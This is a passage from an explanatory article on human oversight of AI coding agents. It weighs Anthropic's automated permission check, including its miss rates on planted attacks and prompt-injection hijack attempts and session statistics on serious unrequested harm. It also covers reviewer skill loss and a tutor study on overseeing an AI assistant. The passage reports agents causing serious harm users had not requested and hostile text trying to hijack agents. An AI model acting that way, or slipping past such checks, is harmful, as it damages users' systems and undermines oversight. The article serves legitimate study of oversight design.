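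Later results are better. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Yan cites an independent benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

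Another test provides little evidence of how well the check works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hostile text succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without the check.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions flagged by its safety systems is the closest evidence of what happens when the check replaces people. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data.

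Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have set up their systems more carefully. Some manual sessions may also have had broad standing rules that let commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets such rules aside, so those rules, rather than poor answers to prompts, could explain part of the gap.

Counting only flagged sessions can also make a mode look safer because more of its harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, ten of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they also flagged 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto-mode sessions, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 10/159 = 6.3% in manual mode and 10/417 = 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Auto-mode sessions can run longer, which gives the safety systems more to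 flag. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

The comparison is still useful evidence because it involves people's own work and agrees with the controlled experiment. It suggests that the check does better than typical users, though not necessarily better than careful ones. Anthropic wrote that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such changes are few enough to read properly, and catching a single harmful one can justify many hours of review.

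### Whether reviewers lose the skill

Mitchell and colleagues object that a person who no longer handles routine cases becomes worse at the hard ones. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system does more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what it is doing. The cases left to them are rare and difficult, and require skills they have had little chance to maintain.

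If that is right, the worked example is too optimistic. A reviewer who sees 20 flagged actions might catch most of them in the first month but fewer a year later, after becoming less familiar with what the agent normally does.

The evidence for skill loss is suggestive but indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on declining vigilance and critical thinking among users of automation, interviews in which developers felt distant from the code they had to review, and early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this research measures whether people who approve agents' actions catch fewer errors after months of seeing only filtered requests.

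Routine prompts also seem unlikely to maintain reviewers' skills. A developer who clicks "yes" without reading learns little from doing so. Developers probably lose more skill from no longer writing the code than from seeing fewer prompts, and that happens whether or not the agent asks for permission. People who do read the prompts lose more when they are removed, because reading them teaches what normal actions look like.

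Mitchell and colleagues call expert attention scarce and don't argue that people should check everything. They recommend limiting what an agent may do alone, automating checks that don't need judgment, and reviewing in batches. To replace the practice reviewers lose, they also suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between jobs and face planted errors. A reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break or retraining.

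Planted errors would also counter the prevalence effect, as the bursts of frequent targets did, but they take a lot of time. In the design where the reviewer sees 979.5 requests, 3.4 of them harmful, raising the harmful share to 10% would take about 105 planted errors. In the design with 20 flagged requests, most are already harmful, so the reviewer needs practice at recognising sound ones.

### Eight tutors and an AI assistant

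Too many reviews can make oversight worse, but reducing the number doesn't necessarily make the work engaging. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors with a much lighter load. For three months, the tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. The students had 2,493 interactions with it, but each tutor had to review only five conversations a week, after they had taken place and with no agent waiting for an answer. The tutors found the workload manageable but called the task boring, tedious and "like a chore".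 One said it was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons".

After two months, the researchers added several features to the interface. The tutors most valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page where they could share interesting ones with each other. The filter made the work more varied, and the sharing created a sense of community. These features don't necessarily make review safer, because tutors may choose the most interesting conversations and leave the most harmful ones unread.

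The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the tutors' feedback before exposing students to changes based on it, so the researchers used it to change the assistant only once. Because the feedback had little effect yet, the interface couldn't show the tutors that their work made a difference, and they remained unsure whether their comments mattered. Reviewers may have the same problem if their comments are supposed to improve an agent's later behaviour, but not if their rejection stops an email at once.

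The tutors also lacked a shared standard for what the assistant should do. One realised they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but someone in charge has to decide what it is.

The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. But the missing standard would affect any measure of errors too. If the shop's owner has never decided whether to refund a coat returned one day late, two managers may answer the same request differently, even if it is the only one they get that day.
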